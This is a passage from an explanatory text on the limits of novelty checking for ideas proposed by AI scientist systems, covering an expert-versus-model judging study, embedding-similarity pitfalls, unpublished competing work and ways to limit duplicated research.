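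Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, made that comparison for research questions in computer science. They used language models to reconstruct the questions behind 746 published papers, then gave other models the earlier work that had influenced those papers and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts compared GPT-5.5's best question with the one reconstructed from the paper, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they found less obvious. Two models judged the same pairs.

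| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, so non-obviousness is partly a matter of taste. But both preferred the authors' questions, even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts and the authors had one. The study was small, with only 50 pairs, and it measured how surprising a question is, not whether someone has already published it.

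The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They also noticed that the questions were worded like the descriptions of research gaps in papers, and the model judges may have been rewarding that wording. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini how closely each question was tied to a single source, its scores agreed with the experts' view. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is broader, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35. Asking a model judge something this specific may get more reliable answers than asking it to rate novelty in general.

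Embedding similarity was also misleading. In one test, the authors' questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to the background papers, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5.5's questions. A system that treats distance from earlier papers as novelty would have rated GPT-5.5's questions slightly more novel, although the experts considered them more obvious.

### Work that nobody has published yet

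No novelty check can find a competing project that hasn't been made public. Paper A appeared in May, so work on its learned deletion method must have begun some time before that. If an AI scientist system had proposed the same method in April, even a perfect search of every database would have found nothing. The system could then have spent weeks on experiments and finished after paper A came out.

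Papers that other groups publish during a project can add a lot to the share of stale ideas. Suppose that each of the 63 new ideas among the 72 that passed the check has a 2% chance per month of appearing in someone else's paper. Over a six-month project, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, so other groups would publish about seven of the 63 first. Together with the nine duplicates that the check missed, about 16 of the 72 ideas, or 22%, would be stale by the end.

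Duplication may be more likely when several laboratories use the same language model. Si and colleagues' agent discarded about 95% of its ideas on a topic as near-duplicates of one another. Two groups that give the same model the same new papers could easily produce the same proposal, and neither would find the other's in a search.

Public registers of planned research can reveal some of this work early. ClinicalTrials.gov, one of the databases that Weidener and colleagues' literature agent searches, lists many trials before they have results. A search there could show that a proposed trial of fish oil duplicates one that is still recruiting patients. Most fields have no comparable register, and companies often keep their projects secret.

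Elsewhere, a system can limit the damage by finishing sooner and by repeating the check, particularly before an expensive experiment and before submission. In the example, a check just before submission that caught 70% of duplicates would find about five of the seven overtaken ideas, but only after the experiments had been run. The system should also report a specific result, such as "No match in Semantic Scholar on 5 December 2026", rather than call the idea "novel", so that other researchers can test and update the claim.
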